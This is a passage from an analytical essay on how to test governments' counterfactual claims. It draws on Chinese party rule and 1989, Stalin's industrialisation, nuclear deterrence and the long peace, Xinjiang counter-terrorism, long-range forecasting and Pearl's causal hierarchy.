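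Wei's claim about stability is stronger, because a Chinese leader in 1989 could reasonably have feared collapse. China had high inflation, protests in many cities and a divided leadership. The Soviet leadership was more tolerant of its critics, and the Soviet Union collapsed two years later. Chiu and colleagues include an essay by Jude Blanchette, who counts 1989 among the party's "near-death experiences", along with the Kuomintang's attack on it in 1927.

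But the party's collapse was not the only alternative to shooting protesters. The students mainly wanted talks with the government, a freer press, action against corruption and the withdrawal of a hostile newspaper editorial. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, favoured conciliation and lost his job for it. The smallest change to history would be for Zhao's view to have prevailed. The party would still have been in power immediately afterwards, though what would have happened over the following years is much less clear.

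Other governments in the region made concessions to protesters. South Korea's military-backed rulers gave in to huge protests in June 1987 and allowed a direct presidential election, which their own candidate won. After thousands of students occupied a square in Taipei in March 1990, President Lee Teng-hui met their representatives and promised a conference on reform, and his party, the Kuomintang, stayed in power for another ten years. Mongolia's Communists also gave way to protesters in 1990 and then won the first multi-party election. None of these countries fell into chaos, though South Korea and Taiwan were much richer than China, and Mongolia had only about two million people. Wei defends the crackdown by comparing it only with the worst alternative, as Xi does when he defends zero-COVID.

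### What usually follows when an autocracy falls

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a set of similar cases. For the fall of a ruling party, the best source is Geddes and colleagues' data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. They count a regime as fallen when the group that supplies the leaders changes, so Iran's 1979 revolution counts even though it replaced one autocracy with another.

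More than half of the autocracies that fell were replaced by a new autocracy, but democracy has become a more common outcome since the Cold War. If the 1990 to 2010 pattern holds, about two in three dominant-party regimes that fall will become democracies, compared with about half of personalist regimes, in which one leader has wide control over policy and appointments. Putin's Russia is closer to a personalist regime, so the dominant-party rate used for China is not a good guide to Russia.

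How a regime ends matters even more. Geddes and colleagues call a transition coerced if it results from a coup, uprising, rebellion or foreign invasion. Fewer than one in five coerced transitions led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that came through elections or rule changes by insiders. Countries where rulers negotiate may differ in other ways that Geddes and colleagues do not control for, so the comparison doesn't prove that force prevents democracy.

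Whether a new regime is democratic or autocratic doesn't determine whether the country is chaotic, however. The fates of communist states are better evidence of whether chaos follows. Of the 16 that Geddes and colleagues count in 1988, the regime survived in five, including China. Five others became democracies within their old borders. Afghanistan fell to warlords, and the remaining five (the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and South Yemen) ceased to exist. If each new state counts separately, 17 of 28 democratised, or 61%.

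Eleven communist regimes fell. Within about five years, wars that killed more than a thousand people had started or continued on the territory of four of them: the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and South Yemen. That is a base rate for large-scale violence of a little over a third, but the sample is very small, and the Afghan war had begun long before the regime fell.

The Chinese Communist Party prefers to compare China with the Soviet Union. Both countries were huge, communist and nuclear-armed, and the Soviet collapse led to wars in Tajikistan, Georgia, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Chechnya as well as a deep slump in Russia. But the Soviet Union was a federation of fifteen republics, each with its own government and a constitutional right to leave. Russians made up only about half of its population, whereas more than 90% of China's people are Han Chinese. The Soviet slump also came partly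 from dismantling a planned economy, which China has already mostly done. China could still lose territory or suffer fighting in Tibet or Xinjiang, but a break-up on the Soviet scale seems much less likely.

Economic downturns may also explain some of the disorder that follows a ruling party's fall. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, found strong evidence that regimes of all kinds are more likely to fall during downturns. A slump can therefore both bring down the party and cause unrest. The countries that lost their ruling parties were often in serious trouble already, and some of that trouble would have continued if the party had survived.

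### Does democracy make countries richer?

Democratic governments have their own official narrative, which is that democracy brings prosperity. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues tested this in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) by comparing countries that democratised with countries that did not, adjusting for each country's permanent characteristics and recent economic history. The second adjustment matters because countries often democratise after a slump, and the recovery could otherwise look like an effect of democracy. They estimate that democratisation raises income per person by about 20% in the long run.

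If that gain takes 25 years to build up, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year. This is evidence against the idea that democratisation usually wrecks an economy, but the gain is small next to the differences in the table above. Other economists also doubt the size of the effect. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average of about 10%. In a separate comment, Eberhardt showed that the 20% estimate is sensitive to dropping a small part of the sample. Park, in *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth?*, argues that such research overlooks a "democratic favor channel", the benefits countries may get from foreign powers for being democracies. This resembles Hu's point about American support for Taiwan.

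An average effect of 10% or 20% is weak evidence about China in particular. *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy* examines how large an effect must be for data of this kind to reveal it. Even if democracy raised incomes by 16% on average and the effect differed enormously between two groups of countries, researchers would be unlikely to detect the difference. If the true effect is small, a statistically significant estimate may be far too large or even have the wrong sign. So researchers can't reliably tell from these data whether very large countries, or former one-party states, gain less from democracy than others.

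### How a government can make its own warning true

A patient who has taken steroids for years can die if the treatment stops suddenly, because the body has stopped making its own hormones. This shows that the patient now depends on the drug, but not that the patient needed it in the first place. Doctors deal with the dependence by reducing the dose slowly.

A ruling party can create a similar dependence. Suppose a country with opposition parties, independent courts and a politically neutral army would have a 10% chance of civil war if its ruling party fell suddenly. After decades in which the party has banned or absorbed all of these, the chance is 30%. The party can truthfully say that its sudden fall would be dangerous. But its own policies account for 20 of the 30 percentage points, so that part of the risk shouldn't be counted as a danger the party protects the country from.

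China fits this description in several ways. In the collection by Chiu and colleagues, Anthony Saich notes that the party has no established process for an orderly change of leader, and Yali Chen describes how its leaders work to keep the army loyal to the party. Data on other countries also support the general point. Geddes and colleagues observe that where a regime has prevented mass opposition parties from developing, a popular uprising may be one of the few options left to the opposition. Uprisings are less likely than election victories to end in democracy.

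Rulers' fears about what will happen to them after they lose office can add to the danger. In the same data, 69% of personalist leaders went into exile, went to prison or died immediately after losing office, so they have good reason to hold on to power until somebody forces them out. Leaders of party-based regimes have less to fear from a negotiated exit. When their regime gave way to democracy, 80% escaped these fates, compared with 36% when a new autocracy took over.

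Suppression does not explain every weakness. China had weak central institutions long before 1949, and the Communists did not create the warlords. Taiwan is again the closest case for separating the effects of suppression from those of inherited weakness, because its ruling party left some room for rivals. The Kuomintang banned new parties but let independent candidates stand in local elections for decades, and many of them helped to found the opposition party that eventually replaced it in government. When a ruling party leaves such room, its fall is less likely to cause chaos. The warning about chaos is therefore most accurate about the parties that have done most to suppress their rivals, and it can't count as evidence that their rule was necessary.

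### Was Stalin necessary?

In 1962 the economic historian Alec Nove asked whether the Soviet Union could have industrialised without Stalin's policies. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues tried to calculate the answer in "Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?" (2013).

The case for Stalin starts from the low productivity of Soviet farms. In 1928, agriculture employed 87% of workers but produced only 48% of output, so each 1% of the workforce produced about 0.55% of output on farms and 4% elsewhere. If 20% of the workforce had moved to industry and productivity had stayed the same in both sectors, output would have changed by

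20 × 4 − 20 × 0.55 = 80 − 11 = 69%

Stalin did move workers on a huge scale. *Stalin and Soviet industrialisation*, a VoxEU summary by the researchers, says that about 30% of the labour force left agriculture. To find out whether this required Stalin, they built a model of an economy with two sectors, agriculture and everything else. In a perfect market, workers move from farms to factories until an extra worker adds the same value in both. In practice something always gets in the way, and the researchers measure the obstacle by a "wedge":

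labour wedge = value added by an extra factory worker / value added by an extra farm worker

A wedge of 1 means no obstacle, and a higher number means too few people are working in factories. The model has similar wedges for investment and product markets. The researchers calculated the wedges and productivity trends that reproduce Russia's economy from 1885 to 1913. Then they found the wedges that a market economy would have needed to produce the Soviet figures for 1928 to 1940, although the Soviet Union was not a market economy. Finally, they ran the model past 1928 with the Tsarist wedges and trends to simulate a Russia without Stalin.

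By their estimate, Stalin's policies cost Soviet citizens the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940. Farm productivity collapsed when the state seized the peasants' land and grain, and about six million people died in the famine that followed. The researchers then made assumptions in Stalin's favour, including that the Second World War never happened. Under these assumptions, later gains were worth 16% of consumption, but people born in 1928 were still 1% worse off over their lifetimes. The researchers answer Nove's question with a "definite 'no'".

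The answer is less one-sided for output than for consumption, because Stalin invested heavily at the expense of what people could buy. Sergei Guriev, one of the researchers, says in Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* that Soviet output slightly exceeded the Tsarist trend. *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, the final version of the study, attributes the weakness of that trend mainly to monopoly power and barriers to new firms. Without those obstacles, Guriev says, income per person under the Tsars would have been about 50% higher in 1940 than it was under Stalin. Ivan Korolev got a similar result for output using a synthetic control. In his estimates, a Russia without the 1917 revolution grows steadily in the 1920s but is generally somewhat poorer than the Soviet Union by the end of the 1930s, though this depends on the details of the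 method.

The model can also simulate an economy in which the Communist Party stays in power but does not adopt Stalin's policies. In the 1920s the party had allowed private farming and trade under its New Economic Policy. The working paper found that if productivity had then grown by 0.5% a year, as under the Tsars, Stalin's economy would have overtaken this alternative in output by the end of the 1930s. At Japan's rate of 2% a year, the alternative would have been far ahead. Over twelve years, the higher rate yields about 19% more output from the same workers and machines. The result therefore depends heavily on an assumed rate of productivity growth that nobody can observe. Robert Allen, whose *Farm to Factory* (2003) takes a much more favourable view of Soviet growth, agrees that Russia would have done better to continue the New Economic Policy without collective farms.

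The model's biggest omission is war. Harrison (2008), in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*, argues that Stalin's economy was a response to the shortages that had ruined Russia in the First World War, and that its new factories kept the Red Army supplied in the Second. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also criticises the model for this omission, since it gives no special credit for the heavy industry that Stalin built at Magnitogorsk, far from the German border. A few per cent of consumption would hardly matter if a richer but less well-armed Russia had lost to Hitler. But a Russia without Stalin, or without the revolution, might have faced a different Germany. Under Tetlock and Belkin's second criterion, it is therefore hard to justify removing Stalin while keeping everything else about 1941 the same.

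The model also cannot show whether Russia would have fallen into chaos. The researchers extended the trends of a peaceful period, so they assumed that Tsarist Russia would have no further wars or revolutions. In reality, Russia had a failed revolution in 1905 and two successful ones in 1917. The study is good evidence that economic growth did not require Stalin's methods, but it does not address political order.

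### Experts and their politics

In another study, "Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics" (1999), Philip Tetlock asked experts what they thought of what-ifs about Soviet history. Conservative experts tended to think that Stalinism grew out of the Soviet system, so that removing Stalin would have changed little. Experts on the left, who knew the same history, were more willing to believe that another leader could have produced a milder communism.

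Tetlock also asked experts to imagine that researchers had found new evidence in the Kremlin's archives. Experts whose views the findings contradicted criticized the research methods more than experts whose views they supported. New documents may therefore reduce disagreement among experts less than one would hope. This bias isn't always unreasonable, since surprising results deserve a closer look, but it can let people on both sides keep their opinions indefinitely.

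The way the question is asked also affects the answer. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked experts to break down the ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended in war. Thinking through the separate scenarios raised the experts' estimates of how likely war had been. Hu's essay similarly lists ethnic conflict, separatism in Tibet and Xinjiang, and American interference, each of which makes a bad outcome easier to imagine. But a reader who spent as long listing ways China could have prospered would probably become more optimistic.

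### How far the evidence narrows the answer

Evidence limits the plausible answers more for a collapse tomorrow than for the other versions of the claim. A forecaster could start from how often the fall of a communist regime has involved large-scale war, which is four cases in eleven, then lower that figure because China is richer and less divided than the Soviet Union was, and raise it because nobody outside the party is ready to govern. Reasonable people might reach estimates anywhere between 10% and 50%, and closer to the bottom of that range if the party negotiated its exit. That risk is serious, but much too low to support the claim that "there would be chaos".

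Judging by the evidence, Russia probably didn't need Stalin's methods to industrialise. The evidence doesn't show whether another government would have survived the 1930s or defeated Germany.

For China since 1949, the evidence weighs heavily against the strongest official claims. Taiwan and South Korea make it very hard to believe Xi's statement that China could not have accomplished what it has today without the party. India makes it hard to believe that China would certainly have disintegrated. Hu's more modest claim, that the most likely alternative was worse, remains open. Depending on which country China is compared with, party rule could have tripled its income or cut it by a third, and there is no agreed way to weight the comparisons.

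The claim about 1989 falls somewhere in between. There is little support for Wei's view that the crackdown brought development, and the party could probably have survived without it. It is much harder to say whether China would have been as stable over the next thirty years. If the party's archives ever open, they may show how close its leaders came to following Zhao's advice, but not what would have happened to the country if the leaders had followed it.

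## How long must one wait before a long-run claim can fail?

Many official claims are about the future or about a protection that is supposedly still working, so later events could in principle show if they are wrong. How long this takes depends on how often the disaster would happen without the protection and, for promises, on whether anyone set a date.

### What quiet years prove

Suppose a government adopts a policy to prevent some kind of disaster, and thirty years pass without one. If the disaster had a 2% chance of striking each year anyway, the chance of thirty quiet years under a useless policy is

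0.98<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.55

If the policy works perfectly, the chance of thirty quiet years is 1. That is only 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 times the chance if the policy does nothing. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 65% confident that the policy works perfectly. If the policy halves the risk, the chance of thirty quiet years is 74%, so the record barely helps distinguish such a policy from a perfect or useless one.

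The same thirty years are much better evidence if the disaster used to be common:

| Yearly chance without the policy | Chance of 30 quiet years if the policy does nothing | Odds favouring "works perfectly" over "does nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2% | 55% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 10% | 4% | 24 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.1% | about 800 to 1 |

Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three. After n quiet years, the record can't exclude a yearly rate of up to about 3/n. The rule comes from asking which rate p would produce so long a quiet only 5% of the time:

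(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After thirty years without the event, the true risk could still be almost 10% a year. Ruling out a risk of 2% a year takes about 150 such years.

All this assumes that people know the earlier rate. Governments tend to adopt drastic policies just after the worst years, and better years usually follow, whatever anybody does. A rate calculated from the years just before the policy will therefore often be too high and make the policy look better than it was.

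### Nuclear weapons and the long peace

Governments with nuclear weapons often credit them with keeping the peace. Lord Coaker, a British defence minister, spoke of "the whole success of the deterrent" in the debate published in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference 2026 Debate* (2025). The American government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review supported this claim with a chart of war deaths as a share of world population, which fall steeply after 1945. NATO more cautiously describes preserving peace as the purpose of its nuclear weapons.

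No two great powers have fought a war since 1953, when American and Chinese troops stopped fighting in Korea. How surprising this is depends on which earlier wars one counts. Between 1815 and 1945, the European great powers fought each other in six wars: the Crimean War, three wars over the unification of Italy and Germany, and the two world wars. At that rate, the chance of 73 years without such a war is about 3%. But if one counts only the world wars, the chance of 81 years without another, as there have been since 1945, is about 29%.

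Long periods of peace also occurred before nuclear weapons. *Is War Declining* (Gat, 2019) notes that the great powers kept the peace for 39 years after 1815 and 43 years after 1871. In 1913, a European minister could have cited 42 years of peace as proof that the alliance system worked.

The best-known statistical test, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), covers wars between states in general, using a list of 95 that began between 1823 and 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x<sup>−1.53</sup>. Under such a distribution, a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, and long periods without one are normal.

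Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated histories in which nothing changed after 1945 by keeping each war's date and drawing its size at random from the real ones. Of these histories, 62% had a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) reports his estimate that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out statistically.

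A stricter test makes the lull look less like chance. At the earlier rate of one large war every 6.2 years, we would expect about ten in 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is only about 5%. Clauset's figure is much higher partly because he counted lulls that fell anywhere in the 180 years. That is reasonable, since people chose 1945 as their starting point after seeing how bloody the previous decades had been. He accepts that the risk of war may have fallen, but argues that a dramatic fall would already have shown up.

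Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, think wars have become less frequent since 1950. They object that Clauset's list leaves out many wars in which Britain or France did not recognise both sides as states. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it omits the Opium Wars, so it makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. Their own list has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the pre-1950 rate, about 82 wars would be expected in the next 61 years. There were 49, and the chance of so few at that rate is below one in 10,000.

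For wars above the median size (about 4,200 soldiers killed), the corresponding chance is about 3%. For the largest wars, the evidence is ambiguous, and the conclusion depends on what one believed beforehand. Spagat and colleagues calculated that even for wars above the median size, their test would probably miss a real slowdown of 30%, so failing to find a change is weak evidence that nothing changed.

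Changing the method can matter as much as changing the list. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also used a list of 95 interstate wars from Clauset's source, the Correlates of War project, but found signs of a change for the better, most likely in 1950. Nils Lid Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994.

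Researchers also disagree about dividing deaths by world population, as the Nuclear Posture Review did. Clauset objects that this nearly always makes violence appear to decline, because population has grown so much. Spagat and colleagues consider both the death count and the per-capita rate useful, because the risk to an average person matters too.

Even if war has declined, nuclear weapons may not be the reason. Gat calls them crucial but gives as much weight to industrial growth and free trade, which have made peace more profitable. Spagat and colleagues emphasise the Korean War, in which each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed, with terrible losses. A break in 1950 fits their explanation, but it fits nuclear deterrence equally well, because the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Democracy can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never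 went to war, since only one of them was a democracy.

India and Pakistan fought major wars in 1965 and 1971, but their clashes have been much smaller since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. This supports the claim that nuclear weapons restrain countries that both have them, though it is only one pair of countries.

The long peace is even weaker evidence about the risk that deterrence will fail. By the rule of three, after 81 years without a nuclear attack, the risk could still be as high as about 3.7% a year. Even a 1% yearly risk would mean a 63% chance of nuclear war within a century. The record so far is consistent with nuclear weapons having prevented several wars since 1945 while exposing the world to the risk of one far worse than any of them.

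### No attacks in Xinjiang

In March 2019, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on counter-terrorism in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. It cited more than two years without a terrorist attack as proof that the government's measures worked. From 2017, those measures included detaining people in what officials called vocational training centres. A million or more people were detained, according to outside estimates.

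Xinjiang had a deadly attack or riot every year from 2008 to 2016. Riots in Ürümqi, the regional capital, killed almost 200 people in 2009, and attackers killed 39 at a market in the city in May 2014. In February 2017, men with knives killed five people in Pishan county, and the authorities reported no further attacks before the white paper appeared.

If deadly attacks in Xinjiang had continued at one a year, the chance of 25 months without one would have been about 12%. At four a year, roughly the rate in 2013 and 2014, it would have been about one in 4,000. Two years without an attack can therefore be stronger evidence that something changed than thirty years without a disaster that had a 2% yearly risk.

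The lower rate is the fairer one for judging the detentions, because publicly known attacks had already become much rarer in 2015 and 2016, after a police campaign that began in May 2014 and before the mass detentions. At that rate, the odds in 2019 that something had changed since early 2017 were about eight to one for someone who started out undecided. The odds are much higher now, because officials have reported no attacks since. At one attack a year, the chance of almost ten years without one is less than one in 10,000.

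But the government also controls the reporting. In September 2015, attackers killed at least 16 people at a coal mine in Aksu prefecture, and state media did not report it for about two months. Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds, put the toll at 50 or more. Officials may have concealed smaller attacks since 2017, but a decade of attacks on the scale of 2014 would have been much harder to hide, so the fall in violence is probably real.

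The cause of the fall in attacks is harder to establish. In 2016 and 2017, the authorities also built thousands of small police stations, set up checkpoints and cameras, and recalled residents' passports. These measures arrived almost together, so their timing can't show which of them reduced attacks. Detaining a million people would also prevent some attacks just by locking up potential attackers. The fall therefore doesn't confirm the official theory that training cured people of extremism. In December 2019, officials announced that all the trainees had graduated. This might have tested the theory if the detainees had returned to ordinary life, but courts had sentenced many people from the region to long prison terms, and intense surveillance continued.

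The white paper also compared the government's measures with doing nothing. Nobody knows whether the police campaign of 2014 would have been enough by itself, or whether resentment of the detentions will lead to violence if the controls are ever lifted. Even if the measures did stop attacks, that alone would not justify them. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

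### Forecasts that people wrote down

Promises about the distant future are hard to judge partly because few people have checked how well such predictions turn out. For Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that he could learn little from them. Some were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 didn't define "reliable".

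Precise forecasts could be hard to check too, because the necessary statistics no longer existed or were inconsistent. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody could tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. There was usually no simple baseline, such as assuming that a trend would continue, to show whether a correct forecast was impressive. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever checked the results.

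Philip Tetlock's questions from 1988 and 1997 avoid most of these problems. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change. The researchers scored each answer with the Brier score:

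score = (f − x)<sup>2</sup>

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. These are the results for the 25-year forecasts:

| | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed | 12% | 23% |
| Score for always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Score for always giving the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
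| Non-experts' score | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts' score | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Forecasters beat both simple rules, although one used base rates that nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear status, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, experts did no better than other well-educated people. Tetlock and colleagues projected the errors forward and found that border forecasts would be no better than coin-flipping after just over 50 years.

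These results are encouraging, but the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. The experts' advantage also rests on only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Participants had about a minute per country and a scale in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. Over 25 years, nuclear proliferation experts put it at 11% on average and the others at 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the experts got better scores, as did people who considered deterrence robust. This looks like evidence for deterrence, but a quiet 25 years was likely on both estimates, at 89% and 82%. It favours the experts' estimate by only 1.09 to 1. Had there been a nuclear war, the experts would have scored worse than everyone else. (Language models have a similar problem, since underestimating a rare event costs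 them nothing until it happens.)

Tetlock and colleagues conclude that one run of history can't show whether the yearly risk in those years was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of getting through them safely.

### Promises with and without dates

The UK government's guide *UK Nuclear Deterrent National Endeavour* promises that the country's nuclear policy "will safeguard our nation for generations to come". A nuclear attack on Britain would refute this promise at any time, but the guide sets no date by which it will count as kept. Hu Xijin's promise that history will give the party its highest rating can come true but can never fail, because it has no end date.

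Setting a date can embarrass a government. In 1961, the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to overtake American production per person by 1970 and to lay the economic foundations of communism by 1980. Neither happened, and under Leonid Brezhnev the party instead said the country was in a stage of "developed socialism", which had no end date.

China's leaders have promised to make the country a great modern socialist power by the middle of this century. The promise has a deadline, but the party will decide whether China has met it. The numerical targets along the way are easier to judge. In 2012, the party set a target of doubling the economy's 2010 output by 2020. According to official figures, output rose by about 94%, just short of the target, because the pandemic cut growth in the final year. In July 2021, Xi nevertheless declared that China had achieved the broader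 goal of a "moderately prosperous society". That goal was too vague for anyone to show that China had missed it. Xi has also said that China could double its economy again between 2020 and 2035. That requires growth of about 4.7% a year, so economists can see long before 2035 whether China is on course, provided they trust the official data.

Intermediate targets make evidence accumulate faster. Suppose supporters of a government give it an 80% chance of meeting each five-year target, while sceptics give it 50%. A single target 25 years away can favour the supporters by at most 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 to 1. Meeting five targets in a row favours them by 1.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 10 to 1. If the government misses one of the five, the odds fall to 2.6 to 1. This works only if the two sides state their probabilities beforehand and success on one target doesn't guarantee success on the next.

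For rare disasters, an event that usually comes first can serve as the intermediate target. Suppose a serious crisis between two countries has a 20% chance of occurring each year, and one crisis in ten leads to war. The yearly risk of war is then 2%. If a policy is supposed to prevent crises, 15 quiet years are enough to show that something has changed, compared with 150 if people count only wars. But if the policy is supposed to stop crises from turning into wars, about 28 crises would have to end peacefully, which would take 140 years. Nuclear deterrence is mostly a policy of the second kind, as the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 show. Historians can study how close each crisis came to war, but this takes judgment as well as counting.

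If China's economy doubles by 2035, Xi's forecast will have come true, but that won't settle how much credit the party deserves. For the causal claim to be able to fail, the party would have to publish a forecast of growth under a different system, or name the countries it expects China to outgrow and by how much. Romer and Bernstein made a similar forecast when they predicted unemployment without a stimulus.

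## Can two equally accurate predictors disagree about what never happened?

Two forecasters could agree on every prediction about a country for the next hundred years and still disagree about what the country would have been like without its ruling party. Neither has to be biased or badly informed. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved that two predictors can fit the same observations perfectly, however many they receive, and give opposite answers to a what-if question. They have also worked out what extra knowledge would settle such disagreements. Researchers often have that knowledge about medicines and small policies, but much less of it about one country's whole history.

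### A country where the party has always ruled

Imagine a country where one party has always ruled and order has always held. In the "safe country" model, order holds whoever rules. In the "guardian" model, order holds only while the party rules. With 1 for yes and 0 for no:

safe country: order = 1

guardian: order = party rule

In every year of party rule, both models give order a probability of 1, so both get the same penalty, −log 1 = 0, under the scoring rule that developers use to train language models. But if the party doesn't rule, the safe country model still predicts order, while the guardian model predicts that there will be none.

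Suppose a reader starts out 90% confident in the guardian model, which means odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each year of order multiplies the odds by the probability of order under the guardian model, divided by its probability under the safe country model:

9 × (1 / 1) = 9

After a thousand years the reader is still 90% confident, and a reader who started at 10% is still at 10%.

The two models can still disagree when they include some randomness. If order fails in 2% of years under the party, both models can predict that rate and receive the same penalties, whether or not order fails in a given year. The guardian model can still put the yearly risk without the party at 60%, while the safe country model leaves it at 2%.

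Thirty quiet years can be good evidence for a policy when people know how often disaster struck before it, but here there is no earlier period to compare them with. The quiet years make it less likely that there is a serious danger the party fails to prevent. But people can't tell from them whether the party prevents the danger or the danger never existed.

Similarly, a language model has to learn who holds which view to predict what party newspapers and exiled dissidents will write, but it doesn't have to learn who is right.

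The problem also arises when the data vary but the question lies far outside their range. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, fitted a straight line and a curve to simulated data in which the explanatory variable ran from 1 to 2. Both fitted about equally well and gave similar predictions within that range but very different ones outside it. The usual measures of uncertainty did not reflect this difference, because they assume that the chosen model is correct. A straight-line model in which one more year of education raises annual income by $1,000 also implies that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000.

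A companion paper, *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proves that the farther a what-if question is from the data, the more its answer can depend on the choice of model. King and Zeng applied their tests to research on the effects of democracy and found that many studies included what-ifs with little support in the data.

Some differences between models are harmless. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe two models of a robot's table that list a red block and a blue block in opposite order but lead to the same predictions and decisions. For an official what-if, a difference matters only if it changes the answer. The safe country and guardian models give different answers, so the claim about the party is unconstrained in their country.

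### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues illustrate them with an invented disease in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to it. Only resistant patients get high blood pressure, and doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others.

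| Level | Question about the drug | Answer | Question about a ruling party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many patients survive with and without the drug? | 74% and 32% | Are countries with a long-ruling party more orderly than others? |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took it, or if nobody did? | 25% and 40% | What would happen if someone removed the party? |
| Imagining | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would have lived with the drug? | 2% | This country had the party and stayed orderly. Would it have done so without the party? |

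Anyone who only watched these patients would conclude that the drug saves lives, but giving it to everyone would cut survival from 40% to 25%. Randomised experiments answer questions about doing, such as how giving everyone the drug would change survival. Official claims about the past belong to the level of imagining, because they concern what would have happened in a particular country whose actual history we already know.

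### What experiments leave open

Even perfect experiments can leave such questions open. Suppose a government uses a lottery to impose a strict security law on half of 1,000 similar towns. Let X be 1 if a town gets the law, and Y be 1 if it stays calm. U is a hidden feature of the town, as random as a fair coin. The towns could be in either of two worlds:

no-effect world: Y = U

flip world: Y = X xor U

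The expression "X xor U" is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Hidden coin U | No-effect world, without the law | No-effect world, with the law | Flip world, without the law | Flip world, with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unrest | unrest | unrest | calm |
| 1 | calm | calm | calm | unrest |

The law affects no town in the no-effect world, while in the flip world it calms half of the towns and causes unrest in the other half. The lottery gives the same result in both worlds, because about half of the towns stay calm with the law and about half stay calm without it.

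A town that had the law and stayed calm has X = 1 and Y = 1. In the no-effect world its coin must be 1, so it would have been calm without the law too. In the flip world its coin must be 0, so it would have had unrest without the law. A bigger lottery wouldn't show which world is the real one, because nobody can observe the same town with and without the law at the same time. Bareinboim and colleagues use an equivalent example about a patient who takes a drug and dies. In one model the patient would certainly have died without the drug, and in the other he or she would certainly have lived.

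They also prove that such gaps are normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers models with no causal loops and a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of possible values. In these models, complete knowledge at the level of seeing never settles every question about doing, and complete knowledge of all possible experiments almost never settles every question about imagining. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, for instance when the outcome copies the policy in every case.

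The theorem means that some what-ifs stay open, but not necessarily all of them, and it doesn't establish how wide the range of possible answers is. It also applies only if we make no assumptions about which models are possible. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is not a general impossibility result, and much of their paper is about assumptions that let researchers move from one level to the next.

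With the right assumption, a what-if about a single case can have an exact answer. Suppose a policy adds 3 percentage points to growth in every country, and a country with the policy grows by 5%. Everything else must have contributed 2 points, so without the policy it would have grown by 2%. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) shows that this kind of calculation works whenever the outcome reveals the hidden factors, and that small language models can learn to do it in an artificial task. But the calculation also requires knowing the rule that produces the outcome. The what-if about the towns can't be answered because nobody knows which world is real, even though the outcome reveals the hidden coin in both worlds.

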